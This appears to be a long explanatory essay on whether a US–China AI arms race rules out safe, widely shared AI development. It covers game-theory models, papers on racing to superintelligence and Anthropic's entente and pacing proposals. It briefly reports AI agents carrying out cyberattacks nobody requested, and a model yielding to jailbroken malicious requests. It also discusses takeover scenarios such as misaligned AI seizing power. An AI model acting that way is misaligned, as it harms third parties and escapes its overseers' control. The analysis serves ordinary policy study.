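# Can an AI arms race and benign digital development coexist?

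## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, from translating a letter to identifying a vehicle in drone footage. Companies sell it to the public, armed forces buy it or build their own, and the United States and China lead the world in developing it. Journalists, officials and researchers often call the contest between the two countries an AI arms race, a phrase that already appeared in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons. Some people claim that a world racing for military advantage in AI cannot also develop digital technology safely and for everyone's benefit.

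### Two versions of the claim

The strict version of the claim is that an arms race makes benign development impossible, and the weaker version is that it makes benign development less likely, slower or less widely shared. The two are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

One clear case of digital technology developing well during a real arms race would disprove the strict version of the claim. No number of such cases would disprove the weaker version, because it concerns what would have happened without the race. Testing it requires comparisons, such as between civilian research before and after a military build-up, or between developers under more and less pressure from rivals.

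The weaker version is more common. The United Nations Development Programme's *Hope for responsible technological progress* warns that a zero-sum AI arms race "risks exacerbating" the digital divide and leaving developing countries further behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay on American policy toward China, comes closer to the strict version, at least on safety. It argues that no guardrails for advanced AI can be global without China, and that American policy has shut China out and will keep blocking any global agreement on them.

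### What counts as an arms race

An arms race meets three conditions: the rivals are identifiable, the build-up has a military purpose, and each side adds to its forces because the other has. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War met all three. An army that buys AI software to keep its trucks running, and would have bought it even without a rival, meets only the second.

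Many scholars want a fourth mark, speed. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition: "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic pressures. Wallace treated real growth of 4 or 5 percent a year as ordinary and put arms races above 10 percent. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that military AI does not meet this definition, and people who reject the "arms race" label rely heavily on his conclusion. The three marks set no spending threshold because, as Scharre himself notes, nobody can count AI systems the way one counts ships or ballistic missiles.

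The definition of an arms race matters a good deal for the strict version of the claim. Under a loose definition, the world is already in an AI arms race, and the many useful civilian applications of AI are evidence against the claim. If an arms race must meet Wallace's numerical criteria, the claim may concern a situation that has not yet occurred.

Two other contests often go by the same name. One is commercial rivalry between AI companies, which spend more because their competitors do, but whose aim is to win customers. The University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) calls it tempting but misleading to project this corporate battle onto states. The other is the contest to build superhuman AI first. Its usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for people at most or all mental work, and superintelligence, a system far better than people at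 nearly all of it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reports that Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks and called this necessary to win the race to AGI. This contest is mostly between companies and has an end point, which an arms race lacks. It becomes an arms race to the extent that governments expect the winner to gain a decisive military edge. According to the Cairo Review essay, officials in Washington expect this.

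"AI race" is the broad term for all of this, including the military build-up. It may group too many things together, because *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of five separate AI races between the United States and China alone.

### Four tests of benign digital development

"Benign" is a vague word, and nobody can check the claim until it means something definite. Here it means passing four tests.

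The first test is whether civilians benefit from the technology, for example through better medicine or higher productivity. Scharre expects these uses to bring larger long-run advantages than weapons. The second is safety, which requires developers to test their systems properly, keep control of them, and stop them from helping anyone cause a catastrophe. The third is wide access, meaning that the technology reaches people in most countries, not only those in the leading powers and their close friends. The last is civil liberties, meaning that people keep their privacy, freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary power.

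A technology can pass one of the four tests in a way that makes it fail another. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download and run its models, so access to them is about as wide as it can be. But the Cairo Review essay also notes that Chinese firms have in some cases released advanced models without the guardrails against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that some American companies prioritize. An advocate of the strict version therefore only has to show that the four tests can never all be passed at once during an arms race.

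### The security dilemma and a game for two states

The standard explanation for why states race, even when racing threatens things they value, is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to feel safe make its rival feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a fight. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large inevitably threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to seize.

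Jervis also quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain gained if only it built, and was much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the two railways cancelled out and the money was gone, but Britain's position was no worse than before. By this reasoning, building was the better choice. Jervis points out that the memo leaves out a fourth possibility, that neither side builds.

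Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They call the purest form of this trap a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, apply the dilemma to the race to AGI, though it fits any build-up in which haste endangers both sides.

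In their model, two states each choose between a normal pace and racing, which means going faster with less attention to risk. The state that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either state races, both lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse or war. The table gives the results for the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼.

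| What the two states do | Payoffs if racing costs each side 1 | Payoffs if racing costs each side 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

In the middle column, if the rival holds back, a state gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. A sensible state therefore races whatever its rival does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 by holding back.

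In the right-hand column the danger is greater. A state whose rival holds back now gets 5 by racing and 6 by holding back, so it has no reason to break ranks. Mutual restraint has become stable, and it has done so without any change of heart on either side. The general condition is

c > (½ − x)(A − B).

The right-hand side is the extra chance of winning that a lone racer gains, multiplied by the gap in value between winning and losing. With these numbers it is ¼ × 8, or 2, so restraint becomes stable if the shared danger rises above 2. It also becomes stable if racing adds little enough to the chance of winning, or if the gap shrinks enough, perhaps because the loser can count on a share of the benefits.

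Mutual racing also remains stable, because in the table a state whose rival races still gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. A state's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. At a cost of 3, holding back is better only if the state puts that chance below one in three. At a cost of 10, the threshold rises to four in five. Verification, by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it, therefore matters even when both sides would prefer restraint.

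Researchers disagree about which column describes the world. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence belongs in the right column, as what they call a trust dilemma, because it is so dangerous to everyone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which both states end up choosing sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

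Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for both. They assume, based on expert surveys, that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and then vary how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be. States race if they think it would be mild enough, but if they think it would be bad enough, pausing becomes the best choice even against a rival that keeps racing. That can never happen in the RAND model, where one racer is enough to bring the full harm on both states. Nobody has measured c, and governments act on their beliefs about it anyway.

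Time makes a difference as well. Arms budgets come round every year, so a state can answer a rival's increase with one of its own, and the prospect of that answer can hold both back. AGI, in the RAND model, arrives once and ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a waiting period in which states draw returns from ordinary AI progress. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, r a state's return per round when both hold back, and f its return when it races alone. If each state picks one pace and keeps to it, restraint is stable when

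((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < r − f.

With the numbers in the middle column, the bracket equals 1. The payoff from restraint then needs to exceed the payoff from racing alone by only about 0.11 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but by 1 if the chance is 50 percent. Good returns from careful development, including civilian ones, can thus keep two states out of a race, but they need to be larger the sooner AGI seems likely to arrive.

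### Why AI is harder to sort than a missile

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. So are aircraft and nuclear reactors, and that alone has not prevented arms control. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that whether arms control works depends on two further things: whether an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is integrated into everything else a country does. Ships and aircraft are easier to control because their military versions can be told from civilian ones. Nuclear technology is easier to control because it is confined to a few dedicated facilities, so an inspector at a power plant learns very little about the country's conventional forces.

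AI does badly on both. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a targeting system, and the same engineers can build either. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a supply-chain management algorithm that can also coordinate a swarm of drones. To be sure what a model was for, inspectors would want to see its code, training data and how its owner uses it, which would reveal commercial and military secrets that no government wants to share.

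This contributes to the security dilemma. From abroad, a data centre that serves office workers looks much like one that serves war planners, and a nervous rival will assume it is military. Civilian progress can then provoke a military response even if no military was involved in it. The Cairo Review essay objects that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to its armed forces. That may be true, but an army can still use a model that was built without military use in mind, and can do so more easily if the model is free to download.

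### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but not by much. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, described the gap between the two countries' models as "narrow and fragile" to Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*. China Daily, a state newspaper, puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, sees the gap growing to as much as nine months, partly because of export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools abroad. A small difference in test scores and a lag of several months can both be true. The two industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than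 any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier, against a changing group of dozens in China. A narrow gap is not reassuring in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the temptation to cut corners is strongest when rivals are closely matched.

The two governments are also talking. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported from the meeting, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips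 and export controls. A day later, new American curbs on chips were already straining the truce, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

People look at this mixture of rivalry and diplomacy and come to three positions. Some hold that an AI arms race rules out benign development, or at least does it serious harm. Others hold that military strength is what makes benign development possible, because it protects the societies that produce it and pays for some of the research. Still others think "arms race" is the wrong name for a competition that is mostly commercial, and that the name itself does damage. They divide on five questions:

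1. Does military money help civilian technology, or starve it of funds and people?
2. Does racing make developers and governments less careful?
3. Does rivalry keep AI from the rest of the world?
4. Can one AI system serve both armies and the public, with civil liberties intact?
5. Can rivals compete and still agree on limits?

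## The case that an AI arms race rules out benign development

The people who first made this case worried about weapons, and civilian AI concerned them only indirectly. In July 2015, at a conference in Buenos Aires, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive weapons that pick and attack targets without meaningful human control. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories. By January 2016, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037.

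The signatories thought an arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Unlike nuclear bombs, armed quadcopters that hunt for people don't need expensive, hard-to-get materials. The signatories therefore expected such weapons to become the Kalashnikovs of the future, cheap enough for every army and soon on sale to terrorists and dictators.

The letter connects an arms race to civilian technology in one sentence, where the signatories wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to tarnish the field and create "a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits". Medicine or industry would thus suffer if people who associated AI with killing machines turned against all of it. The letter contains no evidence that this would happen. It compares AI researchers to the chemists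 who supported a ban on chemical weapons, but chemistry is an awkward precedent, because the civilian chemical industry kept growing even though armies used poison gas for much of the First World War. The signatories also did not object to all military AI, which they thought could make battlefields safer, especially for civilians.

In 2017 researchers included this line among the 23 Asilomar AI Principles: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." A separate principle dealt with companies racing to build AI. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) asked researchers about the weapons principle. Dan Weld of the University of Washington shared the hope but could not see what the principle required anyone to do. He pointed out that a race takes two sides, and that each can blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. A declaration does not resolve this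 security dilemma.

### Five premises

The modern case relies much more on superintelligence, which neither the letter nor the principle mentions. Three papers make it most fully. Katzke and Futerman first released *The Manhattan Trap* in December 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) made related arguments the following July in *Against racing to AGI*, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most recent version in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum co-wrote two of the three papers, agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks.

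None of the papers sets the argument out as a single list. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Rivalry leaves less time for making AI safe.
2. Rivals keep secrets, so the public cannot debate or check what they are building.
3. Rivalry stops states from cooperating on dangers they share.
4. Whoever controls the winning AI gains power over their own country as well as over foreign ones.
5. Fear of losing the race makes war more likely.

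If all five hold, development during an arms race fails the tests of safety and civil liberties, and a large enough war would end most of the civilian benefits too.

The first three premises are claims about how people behave under competition. They apply to AI that already exists, and evidence could show them to be wrong. The fourth assumes AI so powerful that its owner could overcome an army. Without such AI, it reduces to the more ordinary worry about surveillance and government overreach. The fifth depends only partly on such AI. Faster weapons can make a crisis more dangerous without superintelligence, but the fear that would drive a state to attack a rival's data centres makes sense only if it expects the rival's AI to be decisive.

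### Time, secrecy and cooperation

The argument about time rests on a model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable AI it has built or released, and a safety range, which extends to the most capable AI it can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research advances the frontier, and tests for dangerous abilities show how close the two are.

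If the frontier is about to leave the safety range, the developer has to stop or slow down. A developer that is racing will be reluctant to do either, and tests of whether a system is dangerous lose most of their value if nobody will act on the results. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests.

A second argument is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as much time to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. People who favour racing answer that researchers need capable systems to study, and that those systems can do some of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but expect a race to pull both people and AI labour towards making systems more capable. The argument assumes that the race brings in no extra safety researchers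 to make up for the lost time, and their paper does not settle whether this is true.

Some of the necessary work is political. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and China and the United States would need time to negotiate an agreement that removed the reason for whichever side lost the race to start a war. Faster AI research does little to speed up either. Secrecy makes both harder, because the public cannot hold a laboratory to account without knowing what it is building.

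Rendall and colleagues add that the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone, because the caution of the others will not help much if that developer builds AGI first. They cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes across 37 countries, including several programmes run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

They are less absolute about cooperation. They argue that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety, but that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War arms race, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The third premise can therefore be true as a tendency, but it has exceptions.

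### Why the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race, and ask what else follows if they are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states care most about their own survival and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence is near or that it would win wars.

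The first assumption, that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, requires a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, or could see what was coming and interfere. The AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities still has leverage over that enemy.

But a rival that understands this has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by sabotage, cyberattack or a limited strike. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a racing state might avoid being stopped. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the state would have no reason to race them. The state might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity, construction and staff. Or its rivals might hold back because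 they expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

If rivals can steal the leader's work, the leader loses its advantage, but preventing espionage gives them more reason to attack.

If the state avoids a war, it still has to control the AI it has built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to fail, but argue that the assumptions used to justify racing imply that failure would be both worse and more likely. An AI that can overcome every foreign army can also overcome the state's own, and a sudden jump in capability leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.

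Even a successful race would be dangerous, because the company, project leader or security agency in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over its fellow citizens as over foreign states, and could stage a coup with little to stop it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions of Americans who want to race are correct, an American victory would probably end democracy, as a Chinese one would. Those Americans usually say they want to protect democracy from a Chinese victory.

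Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend, would not remove the danger. They list five possible catastrophes, by which they mean events as bad as the deaths of at least 100 million people:

- AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- Someone uses obedient AI to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting there first.
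- A series of smaller disruptions builds up until society collapses.
- People hand over decisions bit by bit, because their competitors do, until they no longer control much.

Alignment addresses only the first of these five. They rest on different assumptions, so finding one far-fetched is no reason to dismiss the rest. This makes the paper harder to refute than a warning about rogue AI alone, but it also makes the overall risk hard to estimate, and the paper contains no figure for it.

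Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so not fight over it, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also worry about less deliberate routes to war. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments may each believe that they are stronger and refuse to back down in a crisis. Automated weapons leave less time to think. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway. These routes are the strongest part of the fifth premise because they don't require superintelligence.

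### How the dangers change the game

A state may accept all of this and still race if it thinks its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address this problem by starting with the prisoner's dilemma and changing its payoffs one step at a time.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | One races alone | The state it leaves behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
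| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Add doubts about winning outright | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, mutual racing has become worse, but each state still does better by racing, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Fear of a disastrous race therefore does not stop a state from racing if it can still hope to race alone and win.

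The third row weakens the incentive to race by making victory less valuable. A small lead in AI may not be enough to dominate rivals, and a large one would be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the highest level can withstand a determined, well-funded state. In this row, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, and in the last row it is worse. The last row assumes that cooperation would work and bring large benefits, so a sceptic about cooperation will accept the argument only up to the third row.

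With the final numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. *The Manhattan Trap* uses payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the state it leaves behind, which lowers the threshold to one in nine. The more two states would gain from mutual restraint, the less certain each needs to be that the other will hold back, so imperfect verification can be enough. All these figures are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into anything beyond how they rank.

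### The moral form

In the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching) signed on 15 May, Pope Leo XIV criticises the whole AI race. He explains that to "disarm" AI means to free it from the mentality of "armed" competition, which he finds in business and in the realm of thought as well as in armies. He describes a race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets by people who want geopolitical or commercial dominance. His argument does not depend on superintelligence or on anyone's payoffs.

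Leo's encyclical calls for universal access to the technology and to the education people need to use it, and says slower adoption can sometimes be a form of care. Leo also doubts that alignment is enough, because a small group could still decide which morals the machines follow. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reports that when he presented the text ten days later, he compared his appeal to the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament and added, "Disarming, however, is not enough. We must build."

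In late October Pope Leo applied the idea to weapons, urging the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). That is close to what the researchers asked for in 2015.

Leo's position is closer to the strict version of the claim than that of any of the three papers. If the wish to dominate is what makes AI harmful, then AI built out of that wish is not benign, however many patients it helps. But this follows from what he means by a good technology, so no evidence about medicine or productivity could count against it. Someone who judges by the four tests can agree with him about motives and still find that a technology built for bad reasons has turned out well. Nuclear energy, which he also mentions, supplied homes with electricity during the nuclear arms race.

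### How far the premises reach

The first three premises support only the weaker version of the claim. An arms race that reduces the time for safety work still leaves some, and secrecy and mistrust vary in degree. To conclude that benign development is impossible, one would have to show that the time left is too short for anyone to make AI safe, and none of the papers tries to show this.

The fourth could in principle support the strict version, because if superintelligence gives whoever controls it unchecked power, a race to build it cannot end with civil liberties intact. But the race may not be the cause. Katzke and Futerman themselves raise the possibility that superintelligence is incompatible with democracy however people develop it, in which case a slow, open, international project would end the same way. The race adds haste and secrecy, which again make a good outcome less likely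 without ruling it out.

War could destroy everything that benign development is supposed to bring, but the fifth premise is only about a risk of war. The best way to strengthen the premise is to consider how that risk accumulates over time. Rendall and colleagues say nuclear deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually, even though it has held so far. The same reasoning would apply to an AI arms race that went on for long enough. If the chance of catastrophe were 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 36 percent over 50 years and about 13 percent over a century. A world that kept racing indefinitely would therefore almost certainly suffer a catastrophe. It could still have decades of useful and reasonably safe technology first, so this argument shows at most that coexistence does not last.

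All three papers also have a narrower subject, a race to AGI or superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman separate this from the general American policy of staying technologically ahead of China, which in their view need not involve such a race. They have only one sentence on the direct harm to civilian AI, that military projects might draw resources away from things like medical research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage weaken the fourth and fifth premises as well as the case for racing. The claim that today's military competition already rules out benign development goes well beyond these papers.

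### If the rival races anyway

The main reply to these arguments is that if one side holds back, it may leave the technology to a less careful rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a "healthy lead" and then use part of that lead to work on safety. His proposal is part of a broader case for democracies to lead in AI.

*The Manhattan Trap* illustrates how strong the reply is. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. Suppose it also regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. A state that cares only about its own survival will then build the superintelligence, even though doing so imposes a 10 percent risk on everyone.

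Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement with verification could lower the 20 percent figure, and that the choice reverses once it falls below 10. They consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed, because armies and civilians use nearly the same systems. They argue that a superintelligence project is different because it would need enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside. This is plausible for now, but it would become less so if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run widely available hardware will be enough. Verification of this kind may therefore work only temporarily.

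Racing can also raise the 20 percent figure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI in 2025. Governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the leading models were free to download. A state that starts racing in those conditions may create the rival it fears. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also doubted that the United States was racing consistently, because it had repeatedly loosened chip export controls.

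They question whether the leader would ever give up any of its healthy lead. The plan requires China to do nothing while it falls behind and the American government to slow down once it is ahead. They write that the Trump administration has announced it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment.

These answers are good reasons not to start a race, but they help much less once one has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They call the case unrealistic because no rival is certain to race and restraint makes racing less likely. But the claim that an arms race rules out benign development is about a world where rivals are already racing.

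Even in that world, a state that finds a way to align powerful AI can publish it, and its rivals will have good reason to use it because they do not want to lose control either. Rendall and colleagues recommend this even if every other kind of cooperation fails. If it worked, part of what makes AI safe would spread between rivals in an arms race, as the locks on nuclear weapons did.

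## The case that military strength makes benign development possible

Many people who want their country to win the AI race agree that the technology is dangerous. They think it would be more dangerous in a rival's hands, and that people can enjoy and share its benefits only if nobody can conquer or blackmail them. Western Europe and Japan, for example, grew rich after the Second World War under American military protection.

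The argument depends on the assumptions that AI will soon determine which states are militarily stronger and that someone will build it no matter what any one country does. If so, a state that stays out of the race will end up in a world run by whoever took part.

### The entente strategy

The most developed version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, is mostly about the benefits of AI, which he predicts could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He then discusses who will control AI. In the extracts that North (2025) reproduces with sceptical comments, Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate" and concludes that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

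He calls his four-step plan for this the entente strategy. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), which attacks the plan, quotes its central passage at length.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips, builds AI quickly, and keeps chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries.
2. It uses the resulting lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.
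4. Its adversaries become so isolated that they do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. A temporary lead would be enough at first, because the coalition might be able to make it last.

The plan needs military superiority because an adversary could otherwise ignore the offer and keep competing. It also needs the offer, since most countries would have little reason to help isolate anyone without it.

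In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei sets out the terms for joining the coalition. Members would share chips freely, defend one another and coordinate their safety rules. They might also align their drug approvals so that medicines developed with AI reach patients sooner. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression, including at home. Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop governments from buying personal data in bulk, which partly addresses the fear that a victorious state would turn its AI on its own citizens. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world.

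If all this worked, it would pass the four tests of benign development. But until everyone had joined, it would pass the test of wide access only for members.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies the strategy to China. Anthropic expects AI that transforms economies and armies to exist by 2028 and describes two ways the world might look by then.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing. If an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting them faster in its economy and army and by selling cheap AI to the rest of the world.

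The difference between the two is American policy on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. These figures understate what Chinese developers can use, because some Chinese firms smuggle American chips and others rent them in foreign data centres, which export controls do not cover. According to another study that Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it closed these routes. Anthropic also wants to stop what it calls distillation attacks, in which a company uses fake accounts to collect a rival model's answers and trains its own model on them.

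In the paper, Anthropic agrees with opponents of racing that a neck-and-neck race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. The opponents conclude that rivals should hold back, while Anthropic concludes that the more careful rival should get far enough ahead to stop worrying. As evidence about which side is more careful, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

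Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it would profit if its advice were followed. This is a good reason to check its figures, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Slowing down by as much as one leads

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He proposed three steps, from outside inspectors in each company to coordination with China. But he said developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise China would get ahead. Bauschard (2026) reports and criticises this limit in *The Race to What?*.

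A country that leads in AI can delay its development by up to the length of its lead before its rival catches up, however it spreads the slowdown. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and cuts its pace to half of China's. It loses half a month of its lead every month, so China catches up after 18 months, when American AI is nine months behind where it would have been. If the United States stops completely, China catches up after nine months, and the total delay is again nine months.

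This assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. If China slowed down half as much as the United States did, the United States could delay by 18 months before using up the same nine-month lead.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it for safety work, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Anthropic hopes the United States will have a lead of that length over China by 2028, but describes the current lead only as "at least several months". By these estimates, the United States cannot yet slow down as much as Amodei wants without risking its lead. It would first have to increase that lead or reach an agreement with China.

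Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, disagrees because he thinks America's advantage in compute, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than the few months between American and Chinese models. By his estimate, a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. This is the best argument that a country can be both strong and careful. It depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not stealing the results, and Parrack admits that American companies are not on track to keep out a determined state.

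Others think the lead is too short on any measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slower development, which only an international agreement could provide. He wants the United States to pause and then negotiate. If China refuses, he wants the United States to resume "as slowly as possible without losing", so he accepts Amodei's limit as a last resort. By contrast, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, rejects even a slowdown within the limit.

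In November Amodei repeated that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

### The American government's version

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration argued that whichever country dominates AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. The plan has three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and diplomacy. Through diplomacy, the United States offers complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join its AI alliance, and tries to keep the most advanced technology from its adversaries.

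This resembles the entente strategy, but the conditions for joining are different. A country has to buy American technology and go along with American controls, but it does not have to promote democracy or protect its citizens from surveillance. The plan promises prosperity and security mainly to Americans, and other countries benefit as customers.

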